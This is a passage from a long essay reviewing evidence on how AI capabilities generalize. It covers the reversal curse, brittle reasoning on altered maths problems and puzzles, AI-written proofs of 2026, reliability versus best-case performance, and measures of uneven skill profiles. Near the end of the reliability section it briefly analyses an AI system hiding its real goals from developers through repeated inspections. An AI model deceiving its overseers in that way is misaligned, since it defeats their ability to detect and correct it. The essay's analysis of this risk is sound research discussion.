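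Oddly, showing a model the answer made it do worse. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to recall facts starting from names. When they had models write down a relevant fact before choosing, the fact nearly always began with a name. This works well if the model learned to go from names to descriptions. But a model that had learned about Uriah Hawthorne's symphony only from sentences that began with the description wrote that Xavier Pendleton, another of the options, had composed it, and chose Pendleton. Further training did little to change this tendency.

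This affects how to interpret success on multiple-choice questions. A model could pass by recalling what it learned about each of the four people named in turn, much as Seo and Lim did from outside the model. It would then be using only the forward direction and never going from the description to the name. The fine-tuned Gemini model did not have this help, because its four names were not in the prompt.

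### Current models

The most recent large test of leading models is from February 2026, before Claude Fable 5. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model had stored each fact by giving it the original passage up to the missing words. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. They then asked questions in both directions about the stored facts. If an article mentions Oasis and then the Boardwalk, the club where the band first played, the direct question is where Oasis played its first show, and the reverse question is which band played its first show at the Boardwalk.

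Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts in the direct order and 74% in reverse. Every other model except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse in reverse. On multiple-choice questions the disadvantage disappeared, and some models did better in reverse. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models encode the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. Lin's results leave open the possibility that the models encode it in only one direction and answer the reverse multiple-choice questions by working forward from the options.

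A gap of nine points is much smaller than GPT-4's, but it doesn't show that newer models generalize better. Popular facts appear in many documents, in both orders, and "direct" here refers only to the order in one Wikipedia article. A model that couldn't reverse any fact would still answer many of these questions from other texts. Experiments on invented facts avoid this problem. In 2026, Coda-Forno and colleagues still found near-zero accuracy with ordinary training on Google's Gemma 3, though they used a small model.

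Calderon and colleagues' results for rare facts fit this reading. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages, almost the same share as from the most visited pages. But it could recall only 63.3% of these stored facts, compared with 84.6% for the most visited pages. Rare facts appear in fewer places, so the model is less likely to have practised recalling them in the direction a question requires.

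### Whether search, notes and reasoning remove it

Models reverse facts almost perfectly when the facts are in the prompt, so a model that can search the web or read its own notes can avoid the curse by looking the fact up. This doesn't change what the model has learned, and the failure will return if the model loses the search tool.

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that the reversal curse is one case of a wider weakness, in which models learn what helps with the task at hand and store little of what the same experience implies for other tasks. Psychologists have found that rats explore a maze when they are neither hungry nor thirsty and later, when they are hungry, run straight to food they had passed. The networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained mostly lacked this ability, in mazes as well as with facts. Giving them back the relevant past experience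 helped a great deal, but the experimenters chose which experience to give back. A working system would have to find it alone, and might not search for it. Suppose a model has read that a certain drug blocks an enzyme, and later reads about a disease in which that enzyme is overactive. A search for the enzyme would find the drug, but the model might never make that search if nothing about the enzyme prompts it to retrieve what it read about the drug.

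Long reasoning, which needs no outside source, reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from nine points to two. This is surprising because each question needs only one fact, so there seems to be nothing to work out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why reasoning helps with factual questions in general, though not reversals specifically. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated over and over, its accuracy on one set of questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%, so part of the benefit comes from more computation. Most of the rest came from recalling related facts, which made the right answer easier to reach.

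For a reversed question, a model might list bands from Manchester and check where each one first played. This again uses the forward direction, and it works only if the right band is on the list. The model may also invent facts along the way, and Gekhman and colleagues found that when a model did this during its reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be wrong. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning can make models better at this kind of recall, so some of the remaining gap may close without any change in how they store facts.

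Training on written-out inferences comes closest to removing the curse. In their fine-tuning study, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues had a model write out reversals and other consequences of the training data and add them to it. A model fine-tuned on the expanded data did about as well on the reversed celebrity questions as one with all the facts in its prompt. This method changes the weights, but it covers only consequences that a person or model wrote down beforehand.

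### What it means for the thesis

People also find it slow to recite the alphabet in reverse, and psychologists have long known that lists are harder to recall in backward order. But Berglund and colleagues knew of no effect in people as stark as the one they found in GPT-3. Someone who has learned that Daphne Barrington directed a film may forget her name, but when the film comes up, her name will usually seem more familiar than a stranger's.

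The reversal curse is little evidence against a general thinking skill, if that means the ability to reason about information in the model's context. Models can reverse facts given in the prompt, and as a model writes a long mathematical argument, most of the argument is in its context. So failing to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is consistent with finding a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The curse is evidence against the narrower claim that a model applies this skill to its own knowledge as it learns.

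That weakens one premise of the asymmetry thesis, Bushnaq's claim that training finds general ability because general ability lowers the loss. A model that stored facts in a reversible form would predict its training text better, since the same facts often turn up later in the other order. Yet ordinary training hasn't produced this ability in language models, despite supplying an enormous number of examples. Wang and Sun's result makes the objection less serious, because it suggests that a fairly modest change in how networks represent people and things might be enough to produce the ability.

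The curse also complicates Yudkowsky's contrast between beliefs, which the world corrects, and goals, which it doesn't. Feedback corrects a model only where it has to make a prediction, and a model that can't go from the film to the director makes no false prediction when it reads "Daphne Barrington is the director". Unlike a wrong goal, though, this gap will show up as an error once somebody asks the reversed question. A capable agent could then repair it by looking up the fact or writing out the reversal for its next round of training. The curse therefore weakens the premise that training gives agents their skills more than it weakens the premise that capable agents repair their own skills.

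None of this shows that alignment generalizes further than capabilities do. Developers instil good behaviour by adjusting the same weights, and another experiment by Berglund and colleagues suggests that the curse can also affect instructions. They trained Llama-1 models on instructions about how to answer certain questions, such as what their favourite book was as a child. The models followed the instructions more than 80% of the time when the question was mentioned before the answer, but less than 7% of the time when the answer came first. These instructions taught arbitrary habits rather than values, and training sometimes has broader effects, since fine-tuning on one kind of bad behaviour can make a model behave badly in many unrelated ways. Still, a developer who trains a model on written descriptions of good conduct can't assume that it will follow them regardless of whether the situation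 or the response is described first.

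## What brittle reasoning on unfamiliar problems shows

A model that can't reverse a fact from its training can usually reverse one in its prompt. A word problem or puzzle puts everything the solver needs in the prompt, so the reversal curse can't explain why a model would fail. But in 2024 and 2025, several groups reported that models' reasoning broke down on problems that had been slightly changed or made bigger. In 2026, AI systems proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. These findings are compatible because a proof shows the best a system can do, while failures on altered problems show how easily it goes wrong.

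### Altered school problems

GSM8K is a popular set of more than 8,000 school maths problems for testing models. Its questions are public, so a model may have been trained on them and may do well by remembering the answers. To get around this, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They tested 25 models on the resulting 50 versions of the 100-question test, which had arithmetic about as easy as in the original.

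Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. Changing the names in the questions lowered scores only slightly, while changing the numbers lowered them more. For GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study, the drop was negligible. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. But they also say that some models may have trained on the original questions, which could explain the drop without any flaw in reasoning.

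Scores also varied among the new versions. One small model, Gemma2-9B, scored over 12 points higher on its best version than on its worst. Chance can produce a gap that large. If a model had an 80% chance of getting each question right, and its mistakes fell at random, its best and worst scores on 50 such tests would typically be about 18 points apart. Mirzadeh and colleagues find this kind of variation concerning because they wouldn't expect it from a pupil who understood the maths, but it adds little to the average score, which already shows that the model makes mistakes.

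The researchers also made questions longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. In the hardest version, the price drops again after 25 minutes and any bill over $10 gets a 25% discount, so the same call costs $18. Every model did worse as the questions got longer, and accuracy fell faster with each addition. Mirzadeh and colleagues take this accelerating fall as a sign of pattern matching, since the number of steps rises only steadily. But they note that an extra clause doesn't always add exactly one step.

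The best-known test in "GSM-Symbolic" adds irrelevant details to math problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model tested, in one case by over 65%. Even o1-preview, then among the most capable models available, did significantly worse.

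School problems seldom contain irrelevant numbers, so a solver has some reason to think that the five must matter. Mirzadeh and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the training data probably included only the information each problem needed. But they also showed models eight worked solutions to the same question, with different numbers and no subtraction in any of the solutions. Some models then did much better, while others showed no real improvement. For those others, a misunderstanding about what school problems are like is a weak explanation for the errors.

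In The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell uses the kiwi problem to illustrate failures that she says have persisted as models have progressed, but the models that failed it date from 2024. SimpleBench, a more recent test, has over 200 multiple-choice questions, including trick questions. The SimpleBench Team designed it so that people with a high-school education would beat the best models. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The team has since crossed out its statement that people outperform every model it has tested. Leading models still fall for trick wording, but people seem to fall for it about as often.

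### Larger puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues, tests models on puzzles that can be made larger by adding disks, checkers, blocks or passengers who have to cross a river, while the rules stay the same. It compares pairs of similar models, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3, in which only one model writes out long reasoning before it answers. On small puzzles, the models without this reasoning did as well or better and used fewer words. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, although this happened at slightly larger sizes for the reasoning models. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that both kinds have the same fundamental limitations.

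Small slips can make a model's accuracy fall to zero, which looks like a missing concept. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never notices a mistake. It will solve ten disks about 36% of the time, twelve disks less than 2% of the time and fifteen disks practically never, even though it knows the method.

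A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared the same month. Its human author thanks Claude Opus for doing most of the writing. The comment argues that the experiments confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. A full solution may exceed the length of answer a model can give, and models can recognize this limit to some extent, so a grading program can mistake an answer cut short for a failure to understand. Some of the puzzles also had no solution, which can happen in a river crossing if the boat is too small. The comment adds that the length of a solution is a poor measure of how hard it is to find, and it recommends letting models express a solution in more than one way. For example, a short program can print the moves for any number of disks, and a model that can write one can give the correct method even if it would make a mistake while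 listing 32,767 moves.

But some failures of this period came on problems with short answers, so a limit on length doesn't explain them. The sliding puzzle in Sotala's *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* takes 15 moves, which would fit in a few lines. DeepSeek R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 each made an illegal diagonal move at some point and acknowledged it only when Sotala pointed it out. Sotala also quotes someone who repeatedly beat o1 at tic-tac-toe with the same strategy in one conversation. In the last game, o1 conceded when it was one move from winning.

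These models all date from early 2025 or before, and later ones soon solved the sliding puzzle. The collapse on larger puzzles has probably persisted in a weaker form, because any system that has a small chance of error at each step and doesn't catch its errors will fail once a task is long enough. Better models can complete longer tasks before this happens, and models that can write and run a program may avoid it on puzzles like these.

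### Models with known training data

Nobody outside AI companies knows exactly what their models trained on, so it is hard to tell how unfamiliar a problem is to a model. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) avoids this problem by training models from scratch in DataAlchemy, an artificial environment where the researchers control all the training data. They test the models on problems that differ from the training problems in task, length or format. The models' chain of thought (the reasoning they write out before an answer) was brittle in all three cases. The researchers argue that a model learns to produce reasoning that resembles its training data, so how well it reasons depends on how much a new problem differs from the ones it trained on.

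The control over training data makes this the cleanest of the three studies, but it is also the hardest to apply to a model like Claude Fable 5, because a small network trained on only one artificial world has had little chance to learn anything more general. Results from other experiments of this type also differ. Bhatia's network failed on nearly solved puzzles, while the networks that Wang and Sun trained on symbols did learn the general rule for reversing a fact.

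The explanation is also hard to refute when applied to large models, because any success can be attributed to similar examples in the training data and any failure to their absence. Testing it requires a problem whose solution was certainly not in the data.

### Proofs that nobody had written

Open problems meet that condition, and AI systems solved many of them in 2026. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, lists several. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. On November 23, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic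 counterpart of P ≠ NP. The VP ≠ VNP conjecture had been open since the late 1970s.

The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, this gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its expected value. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, who had announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, released a proof found with Claude. He released it without a paper, as about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

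Lean checks whether each step follows from definitions, assumptions and earlier results. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls this far more stringent than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing. By the next day, independent mathematicians had run several checkers on the proof and confirmed every step. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes their announcement of "full confidence" that it is correct.

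A model that proves an open conjecture can't be recalling the proof, because its training data contained none. The only possible source here is a 900-page draft of a rival proof, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shown to some other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. It is an unlikely source, because the public didn't hear of it until hours after the announcement. Luck isn't a good explanation either, since a single invalid step anywhere in the model's 17 million lines would have made its proof fail.

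Even if the model only combined techniques it already knew, as sceptics who think models work from templates would expect, it proved the Riemann hypothesis that way, so its reliance on templates is no longer a good reason to expect it to fail at new problems. Williams quotes Terence Tao as saying that mathematicians prize problems like this one partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. The proof is too long and rough for mathematicians to say yet whether it contains either.

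A person also deserves part of the credit. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge recalls starting the search in an easier setting, then steering it toward one where two ideas might be combined. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. So the proof shows what Claude can do when an expert chooses the direction, which may be more than it could do alone.

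Famous proofs are also weak evidence of how often a model succeeds, because companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom the ones they don't. A fixed list of problems avoids this. One such list is the second round of First Proof, a set of ten research-level questions. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reported in June that the best model got six or seven right. Another is the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test run by the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. By September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%. So selective announcements alone don't explain the gains in mathematics.

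### Where nothing can check the answer

Mathematics suits AI systems partly because a proof checker can separate valid proofs from invalid ones. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. In fifty independent attempts, it has a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once, and the checker will identify the valid proof. If the same model has a one in ten chance of giving the right advice about a merger, fifty attempts will produce about five good answers and forty-five bad ones, but with no checker to identify the good ones, the same success rate isn't useful.

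A checker also helps in training, since it can score millions of attempts without human graders. Skills learned this way might be strongest in fields where answers are easy to check automatically. Williams suggests that the intelligence that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as maths and coding, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Yudkowsky, by contrast, called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams and Yudkowsky agree about the mathematics but disagree about what other abilities come with it, so the proof can't settle the question.

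*FrontierMat* (2026) tests models on problems from materials research and development, a field without a proof checker. GPT-6 Astra ranked first among the five general-purpose models analysed, but all five failed 129 of the problems. These results would have been hard to predict from scores on MaScQA, an older materials test. Two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 94.8% and 94.9% on MaScQA, but their FrontierMat scores differed by 18.7 points.

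Every score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath was low at first, so unsolved problems on a new and difficult test don't show that models have hit a limit. Stronger models tended to do better on most of the FrontierMat problems where models' results differed, which suggests that general progress helps there too. But the mathematical results aren't evidence that models are equally good at materials research, and models may improve more slowly wherever judging an answer requires an experiment.

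### Right once and right every time

Kelly and colleagues designed *Humanity's First Exam* to separate a model's ceiling, the best it can do given several tries, from its reliability, how consistently it is right. The exam's questions come in 136 families of four. Within each family, the wording, objects or layout change but the logic stays the same. One family is about a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

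To get credit for reliability on a family, a model has to answer all four questions correctly four times each, which makes sixteen correct answers in a row. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, gives scores for individual models:

| Model | Families with all sixteen answers right |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 80.5% |
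| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% |
| Weakest of the 18 models | 18.6% |

The models differed much less in how many families they could solve at least once. The five best solved every family at least once, and even the weakest solved over 98% of them. A test that counted a family as solved after one success would have shown almost no difference between the best model and the worst.

GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one try. If its mistakes were random, it would get sixteen answers in a row right only about 70% of the time. It managed 92.4%, so its mistakes must cluster in a few families of questions that it often gets wrong but can sometimes get right.

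Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 of the exam's 544 questions include an image. Misjudged positions, directions or paths account for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects for another 23%. More reasoning helped much less with images than with text. This suggests that the models often misperceive a picture and then reason correctly from the mistake. If so, the exam is weaker evidence of brittle reasoning than its overall scores imply.

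The people who checked the original questions averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than the best models scored on one try. That figure can't be compared with the low sixteen-answer scores, because people who answered the same easy question four times would also make occasional mistakes. Kelly and colleagues also favoured questions on which a failure would look absurd, which is another reason not to treat the scores as typical of ordinary use.

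Agents show a similar gap on longer tasks. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found that over 24 months of new models, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly, and hardly at all on open-ended tasks. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently. They tended to choose the same types of action across runs but carried them out in a different order. Recent models are better at estimating their overall chance of being right, but not consistently better at telling which tasks they will fail. That counts against Bushnaq's premise that capable agents notice and repair their own faulty skills, since an agent that can't tell where it is going wrong doesn't know what to repair.

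### Which of the two the thesis needs

In the asymmetry thesis, capability means what a system can do when it tries, which is much closer to its best performance than to its reliability. A system that solves a new kind of problem in one attempt out of ten has transferred some skill to it. The proofs of 2026 are therefore direct evidence for the thesis's claim that capabilities generalize, at least in mathematics. The kiwi problem and the neon sign count against that claim less than they seem to, because a model that sometimes fails a question may still have the skill to answer it. Repeated failure over many attempts is better evidence that a skill is missing.

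The danger that Soares and Yudkowsky describe also depends on reliability, though, not just a high ceiling. A system looking for a software flaw may be able to fail a thousand times in private and use the one attack that works, but a system hiding its real goals from its developers can't discard its failures this way. If it had a 99% chance of getting through each of 100 inspections, it would get through all of them only about 37% of the time. Unreliable systems are thus more likely to give themselves away, and developers might have some warning while reliability lags behind the ceiling. That would be a reason to expect less harm from the asymmetry, but not to think it doesn't exist.

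People usually hold alignment to a stricter standard than capability. They would say a model can prove a theorem if it succeeds once in fifty attempts, but they wouldn't call it honest if it lied once in fifty conversations. If researchers measure capability by a model's best result and alignment by its worst, capabilities will appear to generalize further almost regardless of what the model learned. This difference makes sense for estimating danger, since a single breakthrough or betrayal may do great harm. But to find out which generalizes further, researchers would have to judge both by the same standard, such as average performance.

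## Whether uneven skill profiles rule out a general ability

Models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others, which seems to support the idea that one general ability lies behind everything a model does. Models also have uneven skill profiles, as even a perfectly consistent model could. This unevenness seems to count against a single general ability, but the two patterns are compatible.

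### A measure of jaggedness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind, in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose measuring jaggedness against people. For each task, take the model's score, subtract the average human score, and divide by the standard deviation of human scores, which is roughly how far a typical person is from the average. The result is a z-score:

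z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

Z-scores are capped at a chosen limit, such as ±3, so that one vastly superhuman skill doesn't outweigh the others. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of these z-scores across tasks. A model that was two standard deviations below the human average on every task would have a J of 0, because the index measures the spread of a model's skills, not their level.

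Morris and colleagues work through an example with two tasks. On the AIME, a maths competition with 15 questions, people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which gives a z-score of 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so the model's 41% gives a z-score of −1.02. With two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores, or about 1.5. The later Gemini 3 Pro had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, which give a J of 0.91.

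Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only to illustrate the method, although they look like a trend toward smoother models. J fell because Gemini improved a lot on one set of visual puzzles, and another pair of tasks might have shown the gap widening. There was also little room left to improve on the AIME. A perfect score gives a z-score of 2.50 on the AIME and 1.57 on the puzzles. Any model that gets perfect scores on both will therefore have a J of 0.47, even if its mathematics has advanced from competition questions to open conjectures.

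J also depends on the choice of tasks. Adding eight maths tests on which Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well as on the AIME would have lowered its J from 1.5 to 0.90 without any change to the model. The choice of people matters too. The example compares the model with experts in maths but with people in general on the puzzles. Few ordinary adults could solve many AIME questions, so against them both models' maths scores would probably reach the limit of 3. J would then be 2.01 for the older model and 1.26 for the newer one.

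People also have uneven skills. If people's maths and puzzle scores were unrelated and followed a bell curve, about one person in thirty would have a gap as wide as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and about one in five would have a gap as wide as Gemini 3 Pro's. The two skills are probably related, which would make such gaps rarer, but a J of 0.91 on two tasks still isn't clearly beyond the human range.

### The general factor

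In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation between test-takers' scores. Researchers look for one with principal-component analysis, which puts all the tests on a common scale and finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. In people, this sum, called the first component, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in scores.

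The share is often higher for AI models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed 19 models' scores on five tests, covering general knowledge, science, programming and two levels of maths. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. The figure was around 66% in Ilić and Gignac's earlier study of 591 models, which Krakauer cites, and about half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which covers a wider range of tests.

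These shares depend partly on the number of tests. If *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component's share is

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) ÷ *k*

so five completely unrelated tests would still give a share of 20%, while thirty would give about 3%.

Some of the agreement also arises because newer models are better at nearly everything, so scores on any two tests tend to rise together, as a growing child's shoe size and vocabulary do. Krakauer therefore subtracted the trend over time from each test's scores. Models that were unusually good at one test for their release date still tended to be unusually good at the others, with an average correlation of 0.71. For that correlation, the formula gives a share of 77%, which is what Krakauer found.

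Test scores also correlate across subjects. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between tests in different categories. It warns that including models from many different years inflates such correlations.

Krakauer thinks the general factor may be weakening. On four tests, it accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 on, when developers began training models to reason at length. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm this. The drop might also come from tests becoming too easy, since small differences between models that all score above 90% are mostly noise.

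Krakauer also sees signs of trade-offs between skills, because after subtracting the first component, the remaining scores on different tests had an average correlation of −0.24. However, subtracting a component that weights five tests about equally produces an average correlation near −0.25 whether or not improving one skill harms another. Each model's remaining scores add up to roughly zero, so any positive score has to be offset by negative ones.

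Researchers also disagree on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić, who found a single factor, with Burnell and colleagues, whose 2023 study found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

### How both patterns can hold at once

Here are invented z-scores for three models, with the jaggedness index for each.

| Invented model | Proofs | Programming | Counting regions | J |
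|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 0.0 | −0.5 | −3.0 | 1.31 |
| Middle | 1.0 | 0.5 | −2.0 | 1.31 |
| Newest | 2.0 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 1.31 |

If each model in a series were one standard deviation better at every task than the one before, its score on proofs would exactly predict its other scores, and a single general factor would account for all the variance between models. The models would still have jagged skill profiles if they were all far worse at counting regions than at proofs by human standards.

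A model's z-score on a task can be written as a sum:

z = *a* + *b* + *c*

Here *a* is the model's overall level, *b* is how well the task suits AI models in general compared with people, and *c* is whatever is specific to that model on that task. In the table, *c* is always zero. A principal-component analysis subtracts each test's average across models, which removes *b*, while the jaggedness index subtracts each model's average across tasks, which removes *a*. So a jagged profile that all models share has no effect on the general factor, however extreme it is.

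A single number can rank the models correctly on every test but be useless for comparing them with people. An average person, who would score zero on all three tasks, beats the newest model at counting regions but only ties with the oldest at proofs, so that person has no single place on the models' scale.

A strong general factor does rule out large values of *c*. Epoch AI found a small value in a second component, which it calls "Claudiness". Claude models did better than their overall level would suggest on tests of working through tasks on a computer, and worse on vision and advanced maths. The component was only borderline significant. The weakness in maths didn't last, since a later Claude model helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture.

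Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, found more variation of this kind in models from around 2025. They asked 30 model versions for as many different ideas as possible on each of 155 scientific questions, such as how to detect a new force of nature. Another model judged whether each idea was new and made sense. Models that produced more ideas on these questions also tended to produce more on similar questions outside science, with a correlation of 0.76. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was strong in condensed matter physics and weaker in nanoscience, while a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was strongest in neuroscience and weaker in fundamental physics. Harder questions in some fields wouldn't fully explain this, because they would tend to make every model strong and weak in the same fields. The experiment had no human participants for comparison, though,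 and few scientists would be equally inventive in neuroscience and fundamental physics.

### Differences between kinds of work

Tests are an imperfect guide to how uneven models are at actual work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August 1 to October 18, the agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models and serving them to users.

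*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the agents as stumbling on core software engineering, but the 25% figure covers only one kind of code. The 79% and 25% figures also don't show jaggedness in Morris's sense, because they don't include a human baseline. Writing that kind of code may be harder for both people and agents than watching for problems.

Differences in task length may also contribute to the gap between 79% and 25%, but they probably don't explain all of it. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, a much smaller gap. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so comparisons over time don't isolate changes in ability.

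METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, uses time horizons to compare models' abilities across fields. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, maths contests and science questions. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer through its screen or a web browser.

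Both horizons were growing at similar rates. A fifty-fold gap is between five and six doublings, so with a doubling every four months, computer use was about two years behind. If the rates stay equal, models will improve at both and the gap will remain fifty-fold. The invented table shows the same pattern, but in standard deviations instead of doublings. Self-driving doesn't fit this pattern because its horizon was doubling only about every 20 months, so it was falling further behind.

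METR calls the individual estimates noisy, and the absolute figures are long out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. But METR still expects large differences between fields, and predicts in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that horizons for all economically valuable tasks will range over several orders of magnitude.

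### Where the unevenness comes from

One explanation is that developers choose what models practise and prefer skills they can check automatically. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and maths, which developers had targeted, but cautions that the speed-up may not extend to tasks that are harder to check. Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on checkable answers may make models' skills more uneven, though they haven't tested this. Heavy practice in a field isn't enough, as the 25% for serving code shows. Such code may depend on details of OpenAI's own systems, which would fit Patel's point that many jobs require knowledge specific to one company.

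A mathematical model by an economist shows how patchy knowledge could produce the same result. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, who credits the term "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, imagines tasks laid out along a line. An AI knows the right answers at scattered points and estimates the answers in between. For a task at distance *d* from one end of a gap of length *L*, its expected squared error is

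*d*(*L* − *d*) ÷ *L*

so in the middle of a gap the error is *L*/4. It is 0.5 in a gap of length 2, and four times as large in a gap of length 8.

Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person walking across spends 80% of the way on the long spans, so the span underfoot averages 6.8 metres over the walk. Similarly, users will encounter an AI's weak spots more often than the number of gaps suggests. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which makes the whole bridge safer, but the walker still spends 80% of the way on the longer spans. On this view, a larger model makes fewer mistakes everywhere but remains just as jagged.

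The AI in Gans's model makes the best possible estimates from what it knows. A system with a perfect general method of reasoning could therefore still have a very uneven profile if its knowledge were patchy. Whether more knowledge changes the profile depends on where it is added. Developers who look for failures and train on them, as Mechanize's engineers do, are adding knowledge where the gaps are largest, which should make the profile more even.

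*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) found that patchy data can't fully explain uneven skills, at least in very small networks. Tsiokos trained networks with about 40,000 parameters to predict the next board in an invented game. Each board puts four masses into five slots. A high total in slot 1 turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and a total in between leaves it alone. The switch sets the odds for the next board. To predict well, the network needs to track slot 1 and remember whether the switch is on, but it can ignore the other four slots.

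After training, a simple classifier could read the slot 1 total from a network's internal state for 97–98% of boards, up from 26–37% before training. For the other slots, its accuracy fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. In another version of the game, where the odds could depend on any slot, all five totals became readable. So although adding up masses is the same operation in every slot, the networks kept a readable total only for slots that could affect the odds.

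The networks' average error was tiny. But after some sequences of boards that Tsiokos constructed as a test, their predictions were off by about 0.25, as much as if they had the switch in the wrong position. In separate runs, most of the boards the networks misread had slot 1 totals close to a boundary between low, middle and high.

Other experiments kept the training data the same and changed how the information reached the prediction. Tsiokos trained some networks to output the totals too. Feeding those totals into the prediction, while still training the networks to output them, cut the number of misread boards by a factor of 2.8 to 17. Networks that received exact totals misread at most two boards when each possible total had its own input, but between 10 and 317 when the totals were given as values on a numerical scale.

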